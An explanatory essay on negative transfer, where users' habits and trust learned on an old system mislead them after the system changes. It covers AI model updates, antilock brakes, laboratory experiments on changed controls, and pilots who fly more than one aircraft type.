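# Negative transfer of users' mental models when automated systems change behavior

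## What negative transfer is and when a changed system causes it

Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes people perform worse on a new task or system than they would have without that learning. Psychologists first studied it in training and skill learning, and researchers have since used it to explain errors by pilots who change aircraft and office workers who change text editors. It can also occur when an automated system is replaced or updated, because what users learned about where to trust the old system, where it fails and how to work around its faults may no longer be correct.

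*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example from medicine. A doctor uses an AI system that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge, and enrols those likely to return in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. Then the developer installs a new version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps following its advice on them.

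During that year the doctor acquired a mental model, a set of working beliefs about what a system will do and when it will fail. Bansal and colleagues reduce it to a function that marks each input as "trust" or "do not trust", but real mental models contain more. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, cites research on a collaborative game in which players' models of an AI agent covered its general behavior, its knowledge of various topics and its behavior in single outputs. The part that matters for the doctor is the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Before the update the doctor had calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. The update changed the system's reliability but not the doctor's trust, so the two no longer matched. It may also have made a workaround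 pointless. A workaround is a habit, prompt or check that a user adopts to cope with a known fault, such as rereading the charts of younger patients because the old version often misjudged them.

A more accurate system can still cause negative transfer because accuracy counts errors without regard to where they fall. Suppose accuracy rises from 95 to 98 percent, and let *n* be the percentage of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong (called negative flips). To gain 3 points overall, the new version must correct 3 + *n* percent of cases. The old version got only 5 percent wrong, so *n* can be anything from 0 to 2. If *n* is 0, users can rely on the new version wherever the old one was right. If *n* is 2, every error the new version makes is new to users. The advertised accuracy is the same either way, so some developers also compute a compatibility score, the share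 of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep *n* small. Bansal and colleagues point out that the usual training objective depends only on the correct answer and the model's confidence in it, not on the previous version. The harm from a new error also depends on the user. If the error involves a patient whose chart the doctor rereads anyway, the doctor will probably catch it.

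Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that nothing guarantees the doctor will notice the change. A system may change through retraining, recalibration or a new interface while the user's mental model still reflects an earlier state. Update opacity is users' inability to tell how or why an update changed a system's behavior. It can arise because nobody recorded the change, because the record is in documents that a clinician has no time to read during acute care, or because the record is too technical to use. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often users go wrong.

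People may also miss the change because they tend to assume that an update is an improvement, according to *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025). The paper cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. But this assumption could also mislead someone who never used the old version, such as a new colleague who had only heard that the system was now better, so the errors it produces are not by themselves negative transfer.

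### The comparison that proves it

*Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) gives the standard definitions. Transfer is positive when earlier learning improves performance in a new setting, zero when it has no effect, and negative when it makes performance worse. The paper also reports a looser definition, under which transfer is negative whenever performance falls below its level in the previous situation. That definition is too broad, because performance may fall after a system changes when the new system is worse or unfamiliar, and in either case someone who had never used the old system might do just as badly.

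Testing for negative transfer means comparing two users of the same new system, one who has used the old system and one who has not. Transfer is negative if the experienced user does worse. The two users must be otherwise alike, so a senior doctor who knew the old version should be compared with a senior doctor who did not, not with a student.

Suppose that in the readmission example, 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients. The doctor accepts the system's advice on the elderly patients and reviews the other 800 cases by hand, catching every error among them. No errors get past the doctor with the old version, but 20 do with the new one. The doctor's performance has dropped, but whether this is negative transfer depends on how a newcomer would use the new version.

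| User of the new version | Cases reviewed | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctor | 800 | 20 |
| Newcomer who accepts all advice | 0 | 20 |
| Newcomer who reviews half the cases at random | 500 | 10 on average |
| Newcomer who reviews every case | 1,000 | 0 |

The doctor accepts the same number of errors as the credulous newcomer, and the only difference is that the doctor also does 800 useless reviews. The doctor accepts more errors and does more useless reviews than the newcomer who reviews half the cases. A claim of negative transfer therefore depends partly on how newcomers behave, and researchers who observe no newcomers have to assume what they would have done.

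Averages can also hide negative transfer. Pennings and colleagues cite a 1985 review by Annett and Sparrow, which held that negative transfer mostly occurs between tasks that are very similar but differ in some essential respect. Transfer between such tasks is positive on the whole, since most of what the user knows still applies. The doctor still knows how to read the screen and when to ask for a prediction. The harm occurs in the few situations where the two versions differ, and it can be serious if one of those situations is crucial. To detect it, a researcher has to measure performance in those situations and not only over the whole job.

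### Three ways old knowledge misleads

Users who rely on their old knowledge of a system can trust it where the new version fails, distrust it where it now succeeds, or take actions that now have a different effect. Antilock brakes (ABS), which spread through passenger cars from 1985, are an everyday example of all three. They pump the brakes automatically to stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during a hard stop. *Antilock Brake Systems (ABS)*, a leaflet from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained them to drivers.

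The doctor's mistake is misplaced trust. A driver who switches to a car with ABS may make the same mistake by leaving only as much room to stop on gravel or loose snow as the old car needed. That may be too little because, according to the leaflet, ABS can lengthen stopping distances on those surfaces. With an AI adviser, misplaced trust leads to over-reliance, which means accepting output that the user should reject.

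Misplaced distrust makes the user hold back even though the new system is working. A shaking pedal and a grinding noise suggest a fault in conventional brakes, but they are normal when ABS is active. A driver who mistakes them for a fault and lifts their foot loses braking when it is most needed. The AI equivalent is under-reliance, which means rejecting or redoing output that the user should accept. For example, someone who once caught a chatbot making arithmetic errors may keep redoing its sums long after it has stopped making them. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it usually wastes only time.

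Negative transfer can also occur when a system change makes a learned action outdated. Drivers of older cars learned to pump the brake pedal to keep the wheels from locking. With ABS, the car does the pumping, so pumping the pedal is now a mistake, and the driver should press firmly and hold instead.

AI developers now warn customers about instructions left over from prompts for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, which often spelled out each step because earlier models needed more help to follow the task. With GPT-5.5, such detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. OpenAI also tells developers to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it. Including the date seems merely redundant, and not every obsolete workaround does harm.

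Expectations can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic warned that customers who liked earlier Claude models doing more than they were asked might have to request this explicitly with Claude 4. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* directs developers to separate guidance for individual models, and the entry for Claude Fable 5.1 lists eight areas in which that model differs from Claude Fable 5. This guidance shows that the makers expect old habits to cause trouble. However, the makers do not report how users with old habits do compared with users without them, and newcomers may well write over-detailed prompts too.

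### What each kind of evidence can show

Pumping antilock brakes is such a natural example of negative transfer that we should check whether anyone has observed drivers doing it.

Accident statistics first raised the suspicion that drivers were misusing antilock brakes (ABS). *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario* (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 1999) recounts an early analysis in which cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. NHTSA thought that such misuse might explain some of the increase, and that the pattern might change as drivers gained experience, but it was not certain. Figures like these can reveal an unexpected problem, but they don't show what the drivers were thinking or which habit, if any, was to blame. They also change over time, and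 a later NHTSA study of data from 1995 to 2007, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that ABS reduced crashes by 6 to 8 percent.

Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, drew on telephone interviews with 3,584 American car drivers. Only about a third thought that a vibrating pedal was normal when ABS activates, and people who owned cars with ABS had similar misunderstandings. These misunderstandings could lead drivers to distrust brakes that are working properly. But someone who has never driven would not know what the vibration means either, so this ignorance is not negative transfer.

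In the 1999 study, 192 drivers on dry pavement and 53 on wet pavement approached a mock intersection on a test track, where a foam replica of a car suddenly slid into their path. None of them normally drove a car with ABS. Carr, Barnes and Crimeni (2014), in *Lay Driver Technique for Crash Avoidance Brake Application*, later examined the pedal force in those 245 runs. They did not find the repeated hard presses and full releases that pumping would produce. Drivers pressed the pedal for the braking they wanted. The habit that was supposed to transfer did not show up, at least in a sudden emergency on a track. Even if it had, the observers would have needed a comparison with drivers who had never learned to pump to tell whether the habit made things worse.

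An accident report examines one event in far more depth, but it also lacks the comparison. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed shortly after take-off from New York, after the first officer, who was flying, responded to another aircraft's wake with excessive rudder. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the airline's simulator training, which included an unrealistic wake-turbulence exercise. According to the board's report, as quoted by Pennings and colleagues, the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to associate such turbulence with a need for aggressive recovery. The investigators were right to hedge, because they can show that an action fits what a pilot learned earlier, but they cannot repeat the flight with a pilot who learned something else.

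User reports appear sooner than other evidence after an AI model changes, but they are harder to interpret. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 22% of discussions about models included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted while the model version stayed the same. A user's sense that the system has changed is therefore weak evidence that an update occurred, and even weaker evidence that old habits caused an error. Such reports do show what people had come to expect and what they did when the system no longer met those expectations.

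Comparing two versions of a model on the same test set can find every negative flip in that set, and therefore every input on which users' old trust would now be misplaced. But because no users take part, the comparison can't show whether anyone relied on the old answers to those inputs or would have missed the new errors.

Only an experiment includes a comparison group of newcomers by design. Researchers can give some people practice on an old system and others none, then test everyone on the new one. *Production of Negative Transfer in a Problem Solving Task* (2005) used pairs of problems that looked alike but had different underlying structures. In three such pairs, working on one problem reduced performance on the other to below the baseline. Pennings and colleagues note that most such experiments took place in laboratories and have little validity for training professionals such as airline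 pilots. Singley and Anderson's 1989 review of the field found that personal anecdotes of negative transfer were very common but convincing experimental evidence was rare.

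## Laboratory experiments on changed controls, and the theory they test

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two contain identical elements. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training, contrasts this theory with the older belief that hard study strengthens the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Their theory implies that the best replacement for a familiar system is one that closely resembles it. But resemblance also leads people to use old habits where they no longer work, and for decades psychologists could not say when it would help or harm.

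### Osgood's theory of interference

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an answer in *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (1949). Researchers already knew that people have trouble learning a new response to an old situation. But nobody makes exactly the same response twice, so even someone repeating a lesson responds slightly differently to the old situation. If every new response caused interference, practice would make people worse at what they practiced.

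Osgood resolved this paradox by separating the similarity of the situations from the similarity of the responses they require. He drew on experiments with paired syllables, including one that Bruce published in 1933. Participants learned a list of pairs, such as answering "kiv" when they saw "req", and then learned a second list. Bruce compared their progress on the second list with a control condition in which both syllables of each pair were unrelated to the first list.

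| Pair in the second list | Change from req–kiv | Learning compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| reb–kiv | Similar cue, same answer | Better |
| zaf–kiv | Unrelated cue, same answer | Better, but by less |
| req–kib | Same cue, very similar answer | Slightly better |
| req–vor | Same cue, unrelated answer | Worse |

Osgood combined results like these in a three-dimensional graph of how much earlier learning helps or harms. If the old and new situations have nothing in common, earlier learning has no effect, whatever the response. The effect grows as the situations become more alike. Earlier learning helps if the response is the same or nearly the same, and harms if it is different. The greatest help and the greatest harm therefore both occur when the new situation looks exactly like the old one. Osgood assumed that the harm would be worst if the new response was the opposite of the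 old one, but he admitted that this part of the graph was hypothetical.

The theory implies that a replacement machine should cause little interference if it looks and works differently from the old one, and more if it looks the same but requires a different action. Pennings and colleagues found the same pattern in several later papers, from fields including aviation, office work and linguistics.

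The theory is harder to use outside the laboratory, because someone has to decide how similar two situations are. Osgood acknowledged that experimenters mostly relied on their own judgment or that of a panel. He also left out studies in which nobody could identify the similarities, and asked where they lie when a student learns French and Spanish at the same time. Changes to complex systems often raise the same difficulty. Changed controls are a good test of the theory because they can avoid this problem, as when two keys are swapped.

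### Why the old action comes to mind

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason explained why people repeat an outdated action. When they are not paying full attention, or when the situation does not make clear what to do, they rely on two shortcuts. The first is similarity matching, in which they recall actions they have used in similar circumstances. If several actions fit, they choose the one they have used most often, which is called frequency gambling. These shortcuts usually work because the most common action is usually the right one. After a control changes, both favour the old action, because the circumstances look the same and the operator may have performed the old action thousands of times and the new one only a few.

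Frequency gambling predicts that the more people have practised the old action, the more errors they will make after the change. Osgood's graph does not contain this prediction, since it deals only with similarity.

People can also keep using a practised method of solving a problem when a simpler one would work. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on this effect, which he called *Einstellung*, a German word for a mental set. Participants had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solved the next few problems. A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3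 = 20), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without that practice generally found the short one.

In another problem the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target was 25. The long method gives 42, and only the short one works (28 − 3 = 25). Many of the practised participants failed this problem, although newcomers found it easy.

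Some of Luchins's participants had never learned the old method, which gave him a comparison that most claims about changed systems lack. In the problem with two solutions, practised participants' habit of using the old method wasted effort, but they still measured the right amount. The habit did harm in the problem with only one solution, where it kept many of them from finding any answer.

### The steelworks death and an experiment based on it

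In 1990 a worker died at a French steelworks in an accident with a machine whose open and close positions were the opposite way round from those on the other machines. Besnard and Cacitti, who describe the accident in *Interface Changes Causing Accidents* (2005), treat it as a case of negative transfer. (Their paper gives the number of other machines as ten in one place and eight in another.)

The accident fits the theory closely. The machines were similar but needed opposite actions, the case Osgood thought most dangerous and had the least evidence about. The wrong action was also the more frequent one, because every other machine at the steelworks required it. This kept the old habit in use, whereas it can fade when an update replaces a system throughout a workplace at once.

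But we cannot tell from the accident whether someone who had never used the other machines would have made the same mistake. Besnard and Cacitti then tested the effect of such a change in the laboratory. Twenty students each completed 108 error-free training cycles with one interface before the researchers changed it. They swapped what the keys did for one group and gave the other group new on-screen icons. Both groups then completed three test trials.

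| Mean errors | Swapped keys | New icons |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Second trial | 1.8 | 0 |
| Third trial | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Average of the three trials | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Errors that would have been correct with the old interface | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The students with swapped keys made six times as many errors as those with new icons. Osgood's theory predicts this, since the keys looked the same but required different responses, while the icons looked nothing like the old controls. Errors fell with each trial, but the swapped-keys group was still making more than one per trial when the experiment ended. Three trials are too few to show how long the problem would have lasted.

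Besnard and Cacitti based advice to designers on this result, but the experiment's main weakness is that no group learned the swapped keys from scratch. The swapped arrangement may simply have been awkward, in which case newcomers would also have made many errors. The best evidence against this is that about half of the errors in the swapped-keys group would have been correct with the old interface, which suggests that the students were repeating what they had learned. But someone who was guessing would also press the old key some of the time. To know how many of these errors came from habit, we would need to know how often newcomers made them.

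The comparison between the groups is also flawed because the students with new icons switched to a different input device. We can't tell whether they made fewer errors because the icons looked unfamiliar, because the icons were easier to understand, or because the new device made them more careful. With only 20 students, the averages for the icon group are based on only a few errors. The result is consistent with negative transfer and with Osgood's theory, but it does not establish either. A stronger experiment would keep the same device for everyone and add a group of newcomers using the swapped keys.

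### Moved symbols on a tablet

A larger experiment kept both the device and the look of the interface constant. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues (2020) gave 54 people a tablet showing a grid of 18 symbols, a simplified stand-in for a keyboard. They saw four symbols at the top of the screen and had to tap the same ones on the grid as fast as they could. After about ten minutes of practice, a third switched to a grid where four symbols had changed places, a third switched to one where eight had, and the rest took a break.

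In the first block of trials after the switch, people were slower than at the end of practice, by 86 milliseconds per tap when four symbols had moved and 170 milliseconds when eight had. The delay was longest for the moved symbols, at about 240 milliseconds, but people also took about 70 milliseconds longer to find symbols that had not moved. The change seems to have made them hesitate even where their old knowledge was still correct. It had no measurable effect on the number of errors.

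Raissi and colleagues did not have a group learn the changed grid from scratch either, but their results allow a rough comparison. Participants learning the original grid became about 300 milliseconds faster per tap before levelling off. After the switch they lost 86 or 170 milliseconds of that gain, so they were still faster than they had been as beginners. Even on the moved symbols they lost slightly less than they had gained. The comparison is not entirely fair, because beginners also had to get used to the task. Still, it provides no evidence that knowing the original grid made people slower than newcomers.

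The experiment did have a proper comparison group for a related effect, in which learning a new system interferes with using an old one. Participants who returned to the original grid after ten minutes on a changed one were slower than before, by 52 milliseconds if four symbols had moved and 95 if eight had. Those who had taken a break instead were not slower. After a second round of switching, the average slowdown across the groups had disappeared. People who regularly move between two versions may therefore learn to keep them apart, at least if the versions are as simple as these.

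### How rare is negative transfer?

Sceptics accept that people can slow down or slip after a change, but doubt that old knowledge often leaves them worse off than having none. Much of their evidence comes from text editors, which people had to relearn as software changed in the 1980s.

Singley and Anderson, whose 1989 review found that convincing evidence of negative transfer was rare, taught people three editing programs in different orders. They described editing skill as a set of 107 rules, each specifying what to do under certain conditions. Some rules applied to all three programs, some to two, and the rest to only one. According to the National Academies chapter, people learned a second program more easily when they already knew more of its rules.

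*Transfer between text editors* (1987) tested a similar model on two editors that differed only in the word order of their commands, a difference that might seem likely to cause confusion. In one, the user gave the verb before the noun ("delete", then the word to be deleted), and in the other the noun came first. The model, which accounted for large positive transfer between other editors, also successfully predicted training time for this pair.

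These findings are good evidence that old knowledge helps overall, but not that it is always harmless. If a user's old knowledge saves an hour of learning, but one outdated command wastes ten seconds and deletes a file, the experiment would still show a large benefit.

Siipola found such a mixture in 1941, in a task in which people replaced symbols according to a code. Earlier practice helped slightly overall, even though people made many errors by giving responses from the earlier task. Osgood cited the result as a case of general practice masking interference.

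A theory based on rules also allows for negative transfer. In Anderson's model of memory, two rules may fit the same situation, and the choice between them depends partly on how much practice has strengthened each one. An outdated rule that still fits what the user sees can therefore be chosen over a newer, weaker one, a process similar to what Reason calls frequency gambling.

In another study of text editors, Walker and Olson (1988) taught people two sets of keyboard shortcuts. According to Raissi and colleagues, knowing the first set did not affect how people learned the second, but learning the second set interfered with the first. However, the participants wrote the shortcuts on paper, so the study tested their memory and not their typing habits.

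Woltz, Gardner and Bell (2000) wrote that convincing demonstrations of negative transfer had been "infrequent" in research on skill learning, but they then produced it themselves. Their participants practised problems that required several steps in a set order, and then met new sequences that resembled the practised ones. Those who had practised more made more errors on the new sequences, as frequency gambling predicts. Their criticism concerned the state of the research and left open how often such errors occur in daily life. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen more recent studies that dealt specifically with negative transfer.

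A better argument for the sceptics is that people adapt quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants learned a set of correct choices, and then the researchers reversed some of them. Participants needed about 100 trials to learn the task and about 50 to relearn it. Those with heavier training needed no more trials to relearn it than the others. Relearning should be faster when part of the old knowledge is still correct, but if practice strengthens old habits, it is puzzling that heavier training did not slow relearning.

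### Old habits under time pressure

One explanation, suggested by experiments on habit, is that people may still prepare the old response after a change but suppress it if they have time. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. They taught people responses to four stimuli, then switched the correct responses for two of them and had participants learn the new ones before the test. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, a later paper on habit research, four days of practice with the old responses led to more habitual errors than a single session, but only when people had little time to respond.

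This is stronger evidence of negative transfer than the experiment with swapped keys. Both groups had to make the same new responses, but one had practised the old responses more. If more practice with the old responses leads to more errors, the old learning must be harming performance.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the effect fades within a single response. Over six days, 28 people completed 1,440 trials in which they saw one of four coloured buildings and chose between a telephone and a bicycle. The researchers then told them that the correct choice had changed for two of the buildings. To continue, participants had to get more than 80% of practice trials right under the new rules. In the test, they had to respond exactly on a tone, and the building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before the tone.

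When people had less than half a second, they were right 64% of the time for the changed buildings and 89% for the unchanged ones. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. They evidently knew the new rules but could not always apply them in time.

The gap combines the harm from the old habit with a lack of practice at the new response, and Rafei and colleagues had no group that could separate the two. People had practiced the correct choice for six days with the unchanged buildings, but for only a short session with the changed ones. Newcomers with equally little practice might also have done badly under such time pressure.

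Time pressure had a different effect when the correct new action was to do nothing. In a companion experiment, 29 people had the same training but then had to stop responding to two of the buildings, because the reward they led to had lost its value. Even with less than half a second to respond, they held back on about 83% of those trials, and having more time did not reduce their mistakes. Under time pressure, stopping an action may therefore be easier than replacing it. However, people also missed more responses to the other buildings when they were short of time, so they may sometimes have been too slow to respond rather than holding back.

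These results help explain why experiments with text editors rarely reveal much harm. Someone editing a document can pause before giving a command and undo a mistake. In the tablet experiment, people who tapped the wrong symbol heard a beep and tried again. An operator who closes a machine when they meant to open it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

This supports the main reply to the sceptics, that a rare error can matter a great deal if it affects a crucial action. Pennings and colleagues note that people can overcome the negative effects of switching text editors with practice, but pilots have few opportunities to practise recovering an aircraft from a dangerous attitude. The same applies to any control that people seldom use. In Besnard and Cacitti's experiment, errors with the swapped keys fell as the students tried again, but with an emergency control, the first attempt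 after a change may be the one that matters.

The reply is right about the stakes, but it does not show that such errors happen at crucial moments. People may take more care with dangerous actions than with ordinary ones, and none of these experiments put anyone in danger. The results on time pressure are also weak evidence about slower work, because they concern delays of less than a second, while a doctor reading a system's advice usually has far longer to think.

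But more time helps only if people have a reason to reconsider. Participants in the time-pressure experiments knew which responses had changed. Luchins's participants had minutes to solve each problem, but nobody told them that the old method had stopped working, and many never looked for another.

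## Studies of pilots who fly more than one aircraft type

Unlike Luchins's participants, pilots who fly two kinds of airliner have studied the differences in advance and trained on both, but they may have to switch from one to the other overnight. Studies of these pilots can therefore show whether old habits cause errors even when people know what is different.

In what the industry calls mixed-fleet flying, the same pilots regularly fly two or more aircraft types or variants. *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015), by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), defines variants as aircraft of one type with different equipment or minor design changes. For example, one variant may have conventional dials and another a "glass cockpit", which has screens instead.

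Airlines want mixed-fleet flying because it lowers training and crew costs and makes scheduling more flexible, according to *The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989), a paper on pilot licensing. The gain in flexibility depends on the size of an airline's fleets. Learmount and Phelan, in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*, a Flight International article written before 1997, reported that Cathay Pacific had 55 complete crews qualified on both the twin-engined Airbus A330 and the four-engined A340. Lufthansa had dropped a plan to share pilots between its A320s and A340s because each fleet had become too large for sharing to improve the rosters.

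IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, does not support mixed-fleet flying. It argues that variations in handling, cockpit layout, technology and procedures make it hard for pilots to stay highly competent and can strain the margin of safety. Learmount and Phelan reported Boeing's answer that nobody had evidence of a serious accident caused by pilots moving between types. This was weak reassurance because few airlines used mixed-fleet flying at the time, and investigators can rarely prove that a habit from another aircraft caused an error. But there was also little research to support the custom of flying one type at a time.

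Manufacturers have tried to reduce the danger by giving different aircraft similar cockpits. These similarities can earn pilots credit towards their training, checks and recent-experience requirements, according to *Cross Crew Qualification*, a white paper from the airline association IATA. Osgood's theory suggests that a common design helps with most of the job but can cause trouble wherever a difference remains, because the pilot must respond to a familiar cockpit in an unfamiliar way. IFALPA similarly warned Learmount and Phelan that subtle changes can confuse pilots most.

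### Choosing which differences to test

Aviation authorities have a method for listing the differences between aircraft. *Operation on More Than One Type or Variant* (2023), a guide for inspectors from Nigeria's aviation authority, first compares two aircraft's dimensions, flight decks, cabins, engines and operating limits. It then compares them system by system, including the controls and indications for each. Regulators use tables of these differences to decide how much training pilots need.

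A table like this describes the aircraft but not what pilots will do in them. A relocated switch may take up as much space as a different response to an engine failure. Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, added a step for pilots who would fly both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777. They looked for places where the pairing could lead to human error and sorted these by their likely consequences. Those with minor consequences were left to the people designing procedures and training. Those that could seriously affect a pilot's performance went forward for testing in a study that collected data over time, including video.

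Video is useful in these studies because it may show a pilot reaching for where the control would have been in the other aircraft. That is much better evidence of an old habit than a score, which shows only that the pilot made an error.

This approach measures performance where the two aircraft differ, so a good average over the whole flight cannot hide the errors. But if the analysts overlook a difference or wrongly classify it as minor, nobody tests it. Some differences are easy to overlook because they appear only when something breaks. Hans-Ulrich Raulf of the German Cockpit Association, who helped to draft European licensing rules, told Learmount and Phelan that flying a Boeing 747 with degraded hydraulics is radically different from flying a 777 whose computerised flight controls have dropped to a lower level of function. He thought it dangerous to concentrate on what aircraft have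 in common.

### Six months on the other aircraft

*Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types* (Lyall and Wickens, 2005) is the most direct test of how often such differences cause errors. In the United States, an airline with an approved mixed-fleet programme has to limit how long its pilots can go without flying one of the aircraft, typically to three months. Lyall and Wickens examined a worse case, in which a pilot flies only one type for six months and then has to fly the other without refresher training.

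They drew their test items from an analysis of the differences between the two aircraft and included unusual situations, such as engine failures and missed approaches (in which pilots break off a landing and climb away), because these seemed most likely to bring out the wrong habits. Even so, they found negative transfer in only a small proportion of the items. They found more cases after the longer gap than after a shorter one. They concluded that mixed-fleet flying was "quite feasible" with these two types, which came from the same manufacturer and had many similarities in design and procedures.

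Much of the trouble arose because the two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off. As a result, their missed-approach procedures also differed, whether or not an engine had failed. Lyall and Wickens believed that making these procedures the same would remove most of the variability they saw in the manoeuvres.

They also recommended harmonising the rules for a static take-off in icing conditions, the crosswind limits, and the altitude for disengaging the autopilot, all of which they linked to pilot confusion. These limits resemble Osgood's most harmful pairing of syllables, in which a familiar cue requires an unrelated answer. For example, pilots need to recall a crosswind limit in both aircraft, but the number is different in each. After Emirates flight 407 overran a runway in Melbourne in 2009, investigators suggested that flying several variants might also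 keep pilots from learning what is normal for any of them.

Even a few affected items could pose a serious risk, because an engine-failure procedure counts the same as any other item in the study's total.

### How the threshold affects the result

Lyall and Wickens say that conventional statistics would have hidden many of the differences they found. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This rule limits false alarms, but in a small study it can also lead them to dismiss a serious problem.

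Suppose ten pilots who have not flown an aircraft for six months and ten who fly it regularly all perform an engine-failure procedure. Three pilots in the first group get it wrong, and none in the second do. If three errors fell at random among the 20 pilots, all three would fall in the first group about 11% of the time. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, although any airline would want to know that three in ten pilots got the procedure wrong. With four errors in the first group and none in the second, the figure would be about 4%, and the difference would be significant.

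A more lenient threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. In 100 comparisons with no real difference, researchers can expect about five false alarms with a 5% threshold and about 20 with a 20% threshold.

The lenient threshold strengthens the study's general conclusion, because an overly strict test is a less likely explanation for the small number of cases found. But it weakens the individual findings. Some of the cases may be due to chance, so each is better treated as a candidate for further testing. This trade-off is sensible for an airline, because an unnecessary hour of training does far less harm than a missed hazard.

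A study cannot detect an error that no participant makes, whatever threshold it uses. If one pilot in 50 would make a certain mistake, about 82% of ten-pilot groups would complete the procedure without anyone making it.

The increase after the longer gap is less likely to be due to chance, since false alarms should be about as common after a short gap as after a long one. But forgetting could explain it. A pilot who has not flown an aircraft for six months may make mistakes because habits from the other aircraft interfere, or simply from lack of practice. *Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots' manual skills, found that recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or experience on the type did. Long-haul pilots, who get little practice at flying by hand, did worse. The study even suggested mixed-fleet flying as a way to give them more of it.

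Lyall and Wickens found problems where procedures differed, which suggests interference. However, engine failures and missed approaches are also rare in normal flying, so pilots might forget those procedures first. Testing pilots who had not flown at all during the six months would help separate the two explanations. If they did as badly as those who had been flying the other aircraft, interference would not explain the problems.

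### One aircraft type with two cockpits

Soo, Mavin and Roth (2016), in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, observed pilots who flew a single aircraft type with two flight-deck configurations. They analysed the crew and instruments together as a "joint cognitive system", because they regarded instruments as doing part of the remembering and calculating in a cockpit. They concluded that the two configurations formed different systems, although the aircraft type was the same. On this view, a pilot who changes flight decks has to learn a new division of work between pilot and instruments as well as the new positions of the controls.

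Some of the errors may involve whole sequences of actions. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, recorded pilots thinking aloud, sat in on debriefings after simulator assessments, and had pilots comment on recordings of their own simulator flights. They argue that much of flying consists of practised flows of movement, or "kinetic melodies", and that the flow from one cockpit can start in another where it does not fit. Reason's similarity matching would explain why the wrong flow starts. If each step then prompts the next, the pilot may complete several wrong actions before noticing.

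Going back to older equipment can also be difficult, even for people who learned it first. *Toward Evidence-Based Decision Making in Aviation* (Mavin, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes research that a university carried out with an airline, where the issues generally concerned pilots returning from glass cockpits to analogue ones. Raissi and colleagues found a similar effect on a much smaller scale: people were slower than before when they returned to their original grid of symbols.

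Unlike the laboratory experiments, these studies describe how a habit can carry over in real professional work. They are less useful for judging how often this happens or whether it leaves pilots worse off than colleagues who have flown only one of the cockpits.

Flying two variants of one aircraft type is not necessarily safer than flying two separate types, because the legal categories are a poor guide to similarity. Raulf told Learmount and Phelan that the Boeing 737-100 and 737-700, which were variants of one type, differed much more than the Airbus A320 and A330, which were separate types. The reassuring result from Lyall and Wickens applies to the pair of aircraft they tested. Pilots might do worse with another pair, even one that a regulator considers more closely related.

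### What training experts have seen

Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, but they may not have the data to fill these gaps. When Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, all of them agreed that the effects of their training are not commonly measured. One reason is that regulations prescribe much of the training. Seven of the experts came from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and medicine. The aviation experts each had more than 10,000 flight hours, and all ten had been instructors for over 15 years.

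One of the experts warned that emergency procedures in different aircraft can be largely the same but differ in details, and said that pilots who change types should train thoroughly on those details. This agrees with the pilot studies, in which Lyall and Wickens found negative transfer in this kind of procedure. Four experts said that pilots may need extra training to unlearn automatic habits from their previous aircraft. Two of the four also reported that some airlines hesitate to hire former military pilots because those pilots learned to fly differently.

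Some of the experts interviewed wanted pilots to train basic skills until they became automatic, so that pilots could still perform them under stress. But experts also said that people revert to old habits under stress, especially when something unexpected happens, and an automatic skill from another aircraft is one of those habits. Because simulators do not reproduce the stress of a real threat, planned tests may underestimate how often pilots revert.

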